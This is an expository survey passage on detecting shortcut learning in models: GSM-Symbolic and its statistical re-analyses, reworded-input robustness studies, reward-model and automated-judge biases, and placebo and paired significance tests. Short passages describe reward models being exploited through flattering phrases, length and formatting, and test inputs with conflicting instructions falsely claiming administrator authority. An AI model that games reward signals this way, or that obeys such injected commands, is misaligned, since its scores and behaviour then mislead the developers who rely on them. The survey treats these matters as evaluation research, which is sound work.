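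Averaging these maps over a dataset could hide a shortcut that affects only some images, so Achara and colleagues sorted the maps into eight recurring patterns. In chest X-rays, the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. The software also used the patterns to pick the riskiest 20% of new images, which accounted for well over 20% of the model's mistakes.

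There is less clear evidence that the models used the highlighted regions. Covering regions relevant to the task usually lowered accuracy more than covering random ones. Covering the shortcut regions often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but the gap between the best and worst subgroups grew in some datasets and shrank in others. Achara and colleagues call these tests inconclusive, partly because covered images are unlike the training data.

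### Planted cues and the unknown miss rate

Most of these results come from tests on shortcuts that the researchers planted or already knew about. Bolaños and colleagues chose the accompanying sounds, and Achara and colleagues deliberately biased their training data. Kumar used Waterbirds, which also has a planted shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava picked BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which shortcuts each one uses. Such tests can show that a method finds a certain kind of cue, but not how often it misses cues that nobody has thought of.

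The searches miss some known cues. People had labelled the online comments for eight identities, including several religions and races. Without seeing those labels, UNMASK produced rules that mention six of the eight, but none that mention "male" or "female". A simpler search for single words that correlate with toxicity found only insults. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search on MNLI with another language model in place of GPT-4o, and about eight of the top ten cues were the same. That agreement is not evidence that the list is complete, because both searches were limited to cues that fit into a line of code and could not have found a shortcut based on topic or style.

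People may also fail to recognise a cue when a method displays it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and dog photographs. They trained models that relied on these cues and compared the explanations for those models with the explanations for normal ones. The methods they tested, including several kinds of heatmap, did not reliably reveal an unknown cue, and did worst with the blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a model used a cue when it did not.

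Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge whether a dog classifier was ready for use. None of the three types of explanation helped participants who did not know about the possible cues. Only one type helped those who did, and only when the cues were visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanation methods differently and offers more hope that some can detect unknown cues.

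SpRAy processes the whole dataset, including any images that contain the cue, which gives it an advantage over a user who sees only explanations of images without the cue. The aeroplane padding is the best evidence among these studies that a search can find something new, because nobody planted it and people had already looked. One success does not give a miss rate, which would require a complete list of the shortcuts a model uses. No such list exists for networks trained on real data.

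## Language models and reward models tested with reworded inputs

A large language model learns from so much text that nobody can list the cues it might use. Its training data may also include questions from a public benchmark, in which case the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. A tester can look for both problems by rewording benchmark questions and checking whether the model still answers them correctly.

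Much of this work uses GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The table shows a problem of this kind and seven ways to change it.

| Change | Problem | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| None | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice Friday's number. How many kiwis does he have? | 190 |
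| New names and numbers | Amara picks 31 plums on Friday and 47 on Saturday. On Sunday she picks twice Friday's number. How many plums does she have? | 140 |
| Paraphrase | Oliver gathers 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 the next day and double Friday's amount on Sunday. What is his total? | 190 |
| Typing errors | Oliver pikcs 44 kiwis on Frifay and 58 on Saturday. On Sudnay he picks twice Friday's number. How mnay kiwis does he have? | 190 |
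| New layout | The original sentences as a numbered list, each in quotation marks | 190 |
| Irrelevant clause | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice Friday's number, but five of these are small. How many kiwis does he have? | 190 |
| Extra step | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice Friday's number, then eats ten. How many kiwis are left? | 180 |
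| Missing information | Oliver picks some kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice Friday's number. How many kiwis does he have? | Nobody can tell |

### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known test of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. Each template sets a range for every number and conditions the numbers must meet, such as giving a whole-number answer. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 variants, arranged as 50 test sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, from open models with two billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-preview. Every prompt contained eight solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

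Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the 100 originals. Gemma2-9b, an open model from Google, dropped from 87.0% to 79.1%, and its scores on its best and worst test sets differed by more than 12 points. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the names in a problem lowered scores less than changing the numbers. The published table gives identical results on the variants, including the standard deviations, for the basic and instruction-tuned versions of five models, so it probably does not contain 25 separate measurements.

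Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. A further cut to $0.30 after 25 minutes brings the price to $24, and a 25% discount on bills above $10 brings it to $18. Adding two such clauses lowered the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9b from 79.1% to 41.8% and that of GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview's rose from 92.7% to 94.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, as it would if the models were matching patterns. But a solver that takes no shortcuts also fails more often on longer problems. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it solves 81% of four-step problems and 66% of eight-step ones.

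The largest drops came from adding a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause as well |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-27b, instruction-tuned | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Llama3-8b, instruction-tuned | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The often-quoted 65% drop is in percentage points, from Phi-3-mini's score on all of GSM8K (83.7%) to its score with the clauses. In the kiwi problem, both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem, without the clause, into the prompt did not help Llama3-8b. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data, where a remark like the one about small kiwis may usually have called for a subtraction, rather than reason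 formally.

### The statistical dispute

The baseline for comparing originals with variants is imprecise, because each model's score on the originals rests on only 100 answers, while its average on the variants rests on 5,000. At an accuracy of 87%, the standard error for 100 questions is 3.4 points, so the original score could easily be several points too high or too low. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for significance as though that score were exact. In 2025, Ivanova and colleagues objected that the test should allow for uncertainty in both scores. The revised version of *GSM-Symbolic* accepts that the results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but rejects those assumptions.

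The same disagreement applies to the variation in scores across the 50 test sets. If Gemma2-9b had a 79% chance of solving every problem, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points from chance alone. The actual figure was 3.0, so the spread is no larger than chance would produce. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that chance should have little effect on a true reasoner's score, because whether someone can solve a school problem depends on whether they understand it, not on the names in it. This is a reasonable standard for understanding, but stricter than most tests of people, who also make slips.

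*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the open models and, using a regression that lets each of the 100 problems have its own difficulty, found a significant change in accuracy for only eight. That is still well above the one false positive expected on average from 20 tests at the 5% level, although the results are not independent because the models all answered the same problems. The other 12 models may also be affected, since 100 original problems are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points.

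The re-evaluation also found a flaw in the variants, whose numbers tend to be larger than those in the original problems. Długosz and colleagues found that the share of integers below a given size differed by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. They measured how demanding a problem's numbers are by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its integers, which gives 3.4 for a problem containing 44 and 58 and 5.4 for one containing 440 and 580. After they adjusted for this sum, the change in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

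Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the models' arithmetic and concluded that the numbers stayed within a range the models handle well. The instruction-tuned Gemma2-9b got 98.9% of its equations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But one solution contains several equations. If it contains four and errors are independent, arithmetic errors would spoil about 4.3% of the original problems and 6.6% of the variants. The larger numbers would then account for about two of the eight points the model lost.

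Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models four other prompts, two with reworded solutions to the example problems and two that asked for a short Python program instead of a written answer. For five of the models, the change in accuracy was not significant with any of the new prompts. When asked for a program, none of the eight models showed a significant effect of large numbers. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop in accuracy remained with both reworded prompts and disappeared with both program prompts, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than learned patterns.

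All 20 of these models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the re-evaluation did not cover irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

### Irrelevant clauses that may be relevant

Some of the original irrelevant clauses are open to interpretation. One problem gives the prices of ten loaves of bread and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39, and a person might well do the same, assuming the donation was mentioned for a reason. Another problem asks what a customer should pay now and includes the clearly irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

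An informal replication in March 2026 measured how much this ambiguity matters. The original problems with irrelevant clauses are not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 variants. On all 945, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. It rejected a mention of last month's sale price, for instance, because a reader might not know which price to use. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by zero to two points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

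This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop, but with only 117 problems, a true loss of several points could go unnoticed. The test may also be partly circular, because the model used to remove ambiguous clauses may call a clause ambiguous for the same reason that the tested models misuse it. When Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the clauses instead, it kept 36% of them rather than 12%, and the two models' classifications agreed only weakly (κ = 0.32). The losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Neither experiment tested people on the problems, though their mistakes would show how misleading the clauses are.

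Another study of the same 100 problems, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), suggests that added sentences mislead some models even when an automated judge has confirmed that the sentences are irrelevant. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 89.3% to 68.3%, while the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely fell.

The 2024 result therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Some small models did worse when only names and numbers changed, and several models used numbers they should have ignored, even in problems with only one sensible reading. The drops had several causes, including larger numbers, weak arithmetic and ambiguous wording, so they do not show that language models in general match patterns instead of reasoning. The accuracy of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the original experiment, barely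 fell when the names and numbers changed.

### Conflicting instructions and impossible questions

Golsefid's study covers more kinds of change than GSM-Symbolic, each at up to five levels of severity. A language model wrote 5,673 edits, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. To pass, an edit had to keep the original numbers, unless the question was meant to be unanswerable. Golsefid assigned most edits a severity level based on how much of the text had changed, because a model asked for a severe edit may produce a mild one.

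The table gives each model's accuracy on the original problems and its accuracy on the altered ones, weighted so that heavily altered problems count more.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors and similar noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
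| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Extra text on the same topic | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

The two strongest models handled every change well except conflicting instructions. But a model's score on the original problems doesn't always predict how well it handles changes. Irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 21 points but didn't affect Phi-4 mini, the weakest of the four.

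The conflicting instructions ranged from a mild suggestion to a command that claimed to come from an administrator. It is less clear that the right answer stays the same for these inputs, because a model that follows a later, conflicting instruction may be obedient rather than confused. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose instructions the developer wants the model to follow.

Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable and checked whether the models pointed this out. When essential information was missing, they did so in 92% to 95% of cases. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, the three commercial models did so in only 7% to 8% of cases and usually calculated a number anyway. Phi-4 mini did so in 47%. However, the prompt required every model to return its final numerical answer in a fixed format, which may have made the models less likely to say that a problem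 was unanswerable. Repeating the test with prompts that allow "no answer" would show how much of the failure is due to this requirement.

### Typing errors and damaged numbers

o4-mini's results suggest that typing errors are no longer a problem for strong models, but a study of newer ones found large losses. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered one character in 10% of the words of each question, either replacing it with a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next character. On average over four benchmarks, neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4 from 90.8% to 81.5% with its reasoning switched off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. Adding fillers such as "um" had little effect on most of the models tested.

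The losses were particularly large in mathematics. Swapping characters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.5% to 56.9%. Zhu and colleagues report that most of the failures there involve numbers, so some of the edits may have changed the problem itself. Unlike a typing error in "Saturday", swapping the digits of 58 gives 85 and changes the correct answer, so a model that solves the altered problem correctly is marked wrong. Golsefid's checks ruled out such edits, and o4-mini lost no accuracy in that test.

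A smaller experiment in the same paper also suggests that many typing errors in the main experiment damaged numbers. Zhu and colleagues describe the typing errors in the smaller experiment as preserving the meaning. With the usual 10% of words altered, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors and 68.2% with swaps, against 69.4% on clean questions. In the main experiment, it scored 51.8% and 42.0% respectively. Other differences between the two experiments could have contributed to this large gap.

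Typing errors that a person would read past can still harm a language model's performance. Text is divided into tokens, which are common words or parts of words, before the model processes it, and a misspelled word often splits into several unusual tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that these fragments receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the processing of the others. They then tried to repair the damage inside four models by restoring the attention pattern, the token content or both. Restoring the attention pattern alone significantly reduced accuracy in three models. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models but did not help Qwen3.5-9B. Each test used 100 problems, so the percentages are rough.

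### Synonyms, grammar and padding

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested separately how changes in wording and grammar affect language models. A language model replaced words with synonyms in one version of each question and rearranged the grammar in another, for instance by turning an active sentence into a passive one. Across 23 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points and new grammar lowered it by 1.64. The difference was much smaller on SQuAD, where the model copies its answer from a passage. There, synonyms lowered the score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 3.38 points, and new grammar lowered it by 2.72.

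Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface patterns of words, but their own example suggests another explanation. The question asks which idea expresses Abraham Maslow's view that some motives matter more for survival than others. The rewording changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong one, "Homeostatic regulation", to "Equilibrium regulation". "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so replacing it removes genuine evidence for the answer, and a psychology student might hesitate too. The language model that wrote the synonyms was told to keep technical terms, but it evidently did not always do so.

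Results for Llama 3.3 70B strengthen this suspicion. Substituting synonyms lowered its MMLU score by 9.3 points. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and the same model lost only 0.9 points on average. The two studies used different mixtures of questions, but such a large difference would be surprising if the model were generally sensitive to word choice.

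Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU (r = 0.84 between log model size and loss), but small models had less accuracy to lose. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7%. As a share of their original margin above chance, the Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters lost 24%, 16% and 16%, and Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters lost 21%, 21% and 17%. Larger models therefore seem somewhat more robust on MMLU. They also tended to lose less on SQuAD and on a set of clinical questions, so the evidence that size can harm robustness is weak.

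Romanou and colleagues tested a wider range of changes. The table shows the average loss over the six benchmarks in percentage points.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
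| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding means extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the question, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases. Each figure uses the most harmful change in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. Chance raises it slightly further. The paper's headline figure of about 21% is based on the loss of 21.6 points.

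Padding the input with quotation marks may have disrupted the format of Llama 3.1 8B's replies, which had to be the letter of an option. It seems unlikely that the padding removed a fifth of the model's knowledge. Similarly, the older Llama 3 8B returned many empty answers when Długosz and colleagues reworded its prompts. A tester should therefore count unusable replies separately from wrong ones, just as an ablation test should count refusals separately.

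Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 answer more questions correctly but hardly reduced its sensitivity to wording errors. Its average loss under three kinds of word-level damage fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

### Do altered questions change the ranking of models?

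People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and an edit that lowers every score equally does not affect that choice. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each benchmark before and after each change, and found that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Even one swap between two neighbouring models counts as an altered ranking. They also report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0.94 after one such swap among six models. Without solved examples in the prompt, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.91 for the mildest changes, equivalent to about two swaps. For changes involving quotation marks and line breaks, it was between 0.63 and 0.67, which indicates a substantial reordering.

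In Kostić and colleagues' study, replacing words with synonyms hardly changed the ranking of the 23 models on MMLU, despite the large drop in accuracy. Kendall's τ was 0.98, so only about 3 of the 253 pairs of models changed order. On SQuAD and the clinical questions, between 9 and 16 pairs changed order. Most of the order survived, although Kostić and colleagues call such rankings brittle, and two models with nearly equal scores can change places by chance. A ranking is still a reasonable guide to large differences between models, but it is less reliable for a lead of one or two points.

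Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of a model's success depends on the wording of a question rather than its content. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in every version, 20% incorrectly in every version, and the remaining 20% correctly in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 70%, and the total variance of right and wrong answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Correctness varies between versions only in the last group, which contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the total variance. The share due to wording is 0.05/0.21, or 24%.

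This share was about half for most open models and above a quarter for the commercial models. The GSM-Symbolic results for Gemma2-9b give a similar figure. If the problems in each set were independent, about 54% of the variance came from differences between versions of the same problem, though those versions also had different numbers.

A high share is not always a sign of sensitivity to wording. Each model answered each version only once, so random differences between runs can also raise the share, and Romanou and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. Guessing can raise it too, because a model that can't solve a multiple-choice question may pick different options after trivial changes. This could explain part of the high share on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, though Romanou and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the models have reached similar levels of competence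 on it.

### Agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching a database and then changing a customer's booking. The wording can change at any step, in the user's request, the description of a tool or the text a tool returns, and a small drop in the success rate per step compounds over the task. If that rate falls from 99% to 98%, the agent's chance of completing 20 steps without an error falls from 82% to 67%.

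In 2024, Yao and colleagues released τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and may phrase the same request differently each time. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks overall. On the online shopping tasks, it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25%. GPT-4o is now an old model. The design also does not separate the effect of the customer's wording from randomness in the tested model's replies. A tester could separate them by repeating each wording several times and checking whether results differ more between wordings than between repetitions of the same wording.

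### Why a reward model's shortcuts matter

A reward model is a predictor that scores the answers of another model. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. If r(a) and r(b) are its scores for answers a and b, a common formula for the probability that a person prefers a is

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

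Developers validate the reward model on held-out pairs by counting how often the better answer gets the higher score. They then train a language model to produce answers with high scores, or generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

Using a reward model to select answers or train a language model can turn a rare mistake into a common one, because both uses favor the answers it scores highest. Suppose that 1% of answers contain a flattering phrase unrelated to quality, and that the reward model always gives these answers the highest scores but otherwise judges perfectly. In a validation set of ordinary answers, only about 2% of pairs contain exactly one answer with the phrase, and the reward model gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is about 99%. But if the developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it contains the phrase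 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect using a second reward model in place of human judgement. As they selected or trained more strongly for the first model's score, that score kept rising, while the second model's score eventually fell.

Length is one of the best-documented cues. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained language models with a reward based only on answer length, and this reproduced most of the improvement they had obtained with ordinary reward models. Longer answers are often more complete, so length is partly genuine evidence of quality. Padding an answer with repetition makes it longer but no better, so it can test whether a model uses length as a shortcut. Format is another cue. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models and automated judges favoured answers with lists, bold type, links or emojis, and that biased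 data making up less than 1% of the training set was enough to strongly bias a reward model.

The data used to validate reward models contain cues of their own, such as the Hogwarts houses that UNMASK found in RewardBench2. *reWordBench*, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025, tests the reward models themselves. It alters the prompts and answers of RewardBench, an earlier collection of preference pairs, in ways that should not change which answer is better. Leading reward models lost substantial accuracy even after minor changes, and some fell significantly below 50%. A model that could not tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so something in the altered text must have systematically raised the score of the worse answer or lowered that of the better one.

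Wu and colleagues then trained reward models to give paraphrases of an answer similar scores. This also made the models more robust to other kinds of change, and roughly halved the drop in accuracy on a difficult part of RewardBench. Answers chosen or improved using such a model beat those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons, a moderate gain over the 50% that would be a tie.

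### Automated judges

Developers also ask general language models to grade answers, and the simplest perturbation test for such a judge is to swap the order of the two answers it compares. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases after a swap. They also lengthened 23 answers by repeating each answer's list in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each wrongly preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. In a 2025 ablation test, Zhao and colleagues gave judges responses that contained no solution, only a punctuation mark or an opening such as "Thought process:", and the judges often accepted them as correct.

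The 2026 studies of reworded questions rely on judges, so a judge's mistakes can look like failures of the tested model. Golsefid used GPT-4o mini both as a test subject and as the judge of whether models had recognised an unanswerable question. The judge used only three of its four possible scores, and Golsefid recommends checking its verdicts against human ratings. Kostić and colleagues used a judge to check free-text answers to clinical questions against a list of criteria. If the tested model repeats an unusual synonym from the question, the judge may fail to match a correct answer to its criterion, and the model will appear to have become worse.

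Romanou and colleagues checked their edits more thoroughly. A language model judged 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts also labelled 35 examples of each of the riskiest changes. The paper reports that 99.8% of the examples kept all the information needed to answer. However, it is easier to judge whether information is missing than whether a clause is irrelevant, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 often disagreed about.

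## Deciding whether a drop in score shows a shortcut

When a model scores lower on edited inputs, a shortcut is only one possible explanation. Each explanation has its own check.

| Possible reason for the drop | Check |
|---|---|
| The model uses a shortcut | See whether the wrong answers are the ones the cue predicts |
| The edit changed the correct answer | Have people label the edited inputs again |
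| The edit made the task harder | Compare with people, or with a task of equal difficulty |
| The edited input looks unnatural | Make a placebo edit that leaves the cue alone |
| Chance | Run a significance test |

Several reasons can apply at once, so a tester who confirms one still has to estimate how much of the drop it explains.

### Errors that follow the cue

If a model follows a cue, its wrong answers should mostly be the ones the cue predicts. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests this with images in which an object of one class has the texture of another. It measures accuracy, the share of images for which the model names the object's class, and the texture-choice rate, the share for which it names the texture's class. With ten classes, evenly spread errors would land on the texture's class one time in nine. If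 a much higher share of errors land there, that suggests the model is using the texture, which a fall in accuracy alone can't show. The check is useless with two classes, because every error names the texture's class.

### Relabelling and difficulty

People who have not seen the model's answers should label the edited inputs to check whether the edit changed the correct answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used software to remove one object from each photograph and had three annotators check 60 pairs. The right object was gone in 93.3% of their judgements, but the question still made sense in only 86.1%. Even a faultless model could therefore have trouble with about one pair in seven.

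Relabelling can change what a whole test seems to show. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) used software to erase lesions from medical images and asked nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whether a lesion was present. The models still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions, so they seemed to be answering from the question instead of the image. However, two trainee physicians who did not know which images had been edited also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The software may often have left signs of disease behind, and a model that reported them may have been right.

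The evidence from colonoscopy is better. Most of the findings that physicians still reported after erasure were in other kinds of image, but the leading models reported 45% of the erased polyps. The physicians read only 32 erased images in all, so this comparison is rough. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes a program that edits chest X-rays, used board-certified radiologists, rather than another model, to validate the edited images.

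An edit can also make the correct answer harder to find without changing it. The best check is to have people answer both the original and edited versions, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS. If that is impractical, the tester can instead run a reference model that lacks the suspected shortcut on both versions. Rubio and colleagues note that a change in recording conditions, such as telephone transmission, harms almost any detector of synthetic speech, while removing a shortcut harms only the detectors that relied on it.

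The study that removed images from medical questions has this problem too. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Illusion of Readiness* that their swapped images may have been harder to interpret than the originals. Doctors' scores on both sets would show how much harder they were.

### Placebo edits

A placebo edit puts the input through the same process as the real edit but leaves the suspected cue or evidence in place. Subtracting the drop in score after the placebo from the drop after the real edit gives an estimate of how much the cue itself contributed.

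Gurram's placebo used the same software to replace a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion untouched. A further placebo replaced a ring of tissue just outside the lesion, in case the models reacted to the place where the edit was made. Gurram then computed an evidence sensitivity gap:

ESG = P(absent or refer | lesion erased) − P(absent or refer | other patch erased),

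where "refer" means passing the case to a clinician. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero. The nine leading models had gaps between 0.27 and 0.47, and a small model that Gurram trained on edited images had a gap of 0.76. The small model reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, so it answered "absent" or "refer" for 90.4%. Its gap implies that it also did so for about 15% of the placebo images, in which the lesion was still there.

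The right placebo depends on the edit. In *Counterfactual Tests*, the placebo was to have the image editor reproduce the photograph without removing anything. This shifted the models' answers less than removing an object did. *Back to the Question* (2026) studies how extra distracting images lower accuracy, and its placebo replaces them with black images of the same size. If the real distractors lower a model's accuracy by 10 points and the black images lower it by 4, the content of the distractors accounts for 60% of the loss.

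For text, a tester can add harmless padding to check whether extra length alone lowers the score. Zhu and colleagues compared typing errors with padding that brought the question to the same number of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4% on clean questions, 66.2% with the padding and 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors, so the padding reproduced 3.2 of the 5.2 points lost. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the drop to the broken-up words rather than the extra length, because accuracy on another set of lengthened prompts was 68.6%.

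A placebo must also be about as large as the real edit, because one that is too large can hide a real effect and one that is too small can make an ordinary disturbance look like the effect of the cue. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which edits the internal states of language models, reports that one of its placebos was about 1.9 times as large as the real edit and others were less than half as large.

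Some placebos have large effects. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers from the same language model. The labels shifted four automated judges' verdicts towards one side by about 18 to 49 percentage points. A tester who tried only meaningful labels might have attributed that whole shift to their meaning.

Sometimes the tester can avoid retouching. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) rebuild the Waterbirds pictures by placing the same bird on a different background, so both versions are composites made in the same way.

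### A significance test for pairs

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) provides real counts for a worked example. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,000 pairs of school mathematics problems. Each pair contained an original problem and a GSM-Symbolic variant with new names and numbers. The table gives the results when the model reasoned in words.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 961 | 18 |
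| Original wrong | 5 | 16 |

Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% on matched problems. If these were scores on two unrelated sets of 1,000 problems, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, below the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level. But most of the uncertainty in that calculation comes from which problems happen to be in each set, so it overstates the uncertainty when the problems are matched.

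McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose correctness changed, the b that went from right to wrong and the c that went from wrong to right. If the edit had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and b − c would have a standard deviation of √(b + c). Therefore

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (18 − 5)/√23 ≈ 2.7.

The drop is significant by this test (p ≈ 0.007). The test leaves out the other 977 pairs because they give no information about the direction of the change.

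The normal approximation is poor when few pairs change. The exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models, gives the probability that 23 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 5. That probability is 1.1%, so the drop is still significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact version when fewer than 25 items have changed.

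### GPT-5 and the 175 medical questions

Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's text-only score from 37.71% (66 correct) to 32.00% (56 correct) on the 175 medical questions that required an image. If these were two independent samples, z would be about 1.1, and chance would be a good explanation for the drop.

The questions were the same both times, so McNemar's test applies. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, a net drop of 10 correct answers gives z = 10/√(b + c). The drop is significant at the 5% level only if z is at least 1.96, which requires b + c to be 26 or less. If b is 18 and c is 8, the drop is just significant. If b is 40 and c is 30, z is 1.2 and the drop is not significant. The exact test is stricter and requires b + c to be 20 or less.

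The two totals do not determine how many answers changed. By the earlier formula for guessing, GPT-5's first score is what a model would get if it could answer 22% of the questions and guessed on the rest. If such a model guessed afresh each time, about 44 answers would change between right and wrong even without shuffling. With 44 changes, z is only 1.5.

Gu and colleagues also shuffled the options with the image present, and GPT-5's score rose from 66.28% (116 correct answers) to 70.85% (124). They suggest that such rises may be random. Chance could also explain the fall of ten answers in GPT-5's text-only score, since the two changes are similar in size. The text-only score also fell by 11 answers for o3 and seven for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This makes chance somewhat less likely, although the models answered the same questions and may have been misled by the same ones.

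Authors should publish the result for every item, before and after the edit, because readers can't run the paired test from totals alone. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) publishes these results for all 19 of its models, so anyone can recompute its results without rerunning a model.

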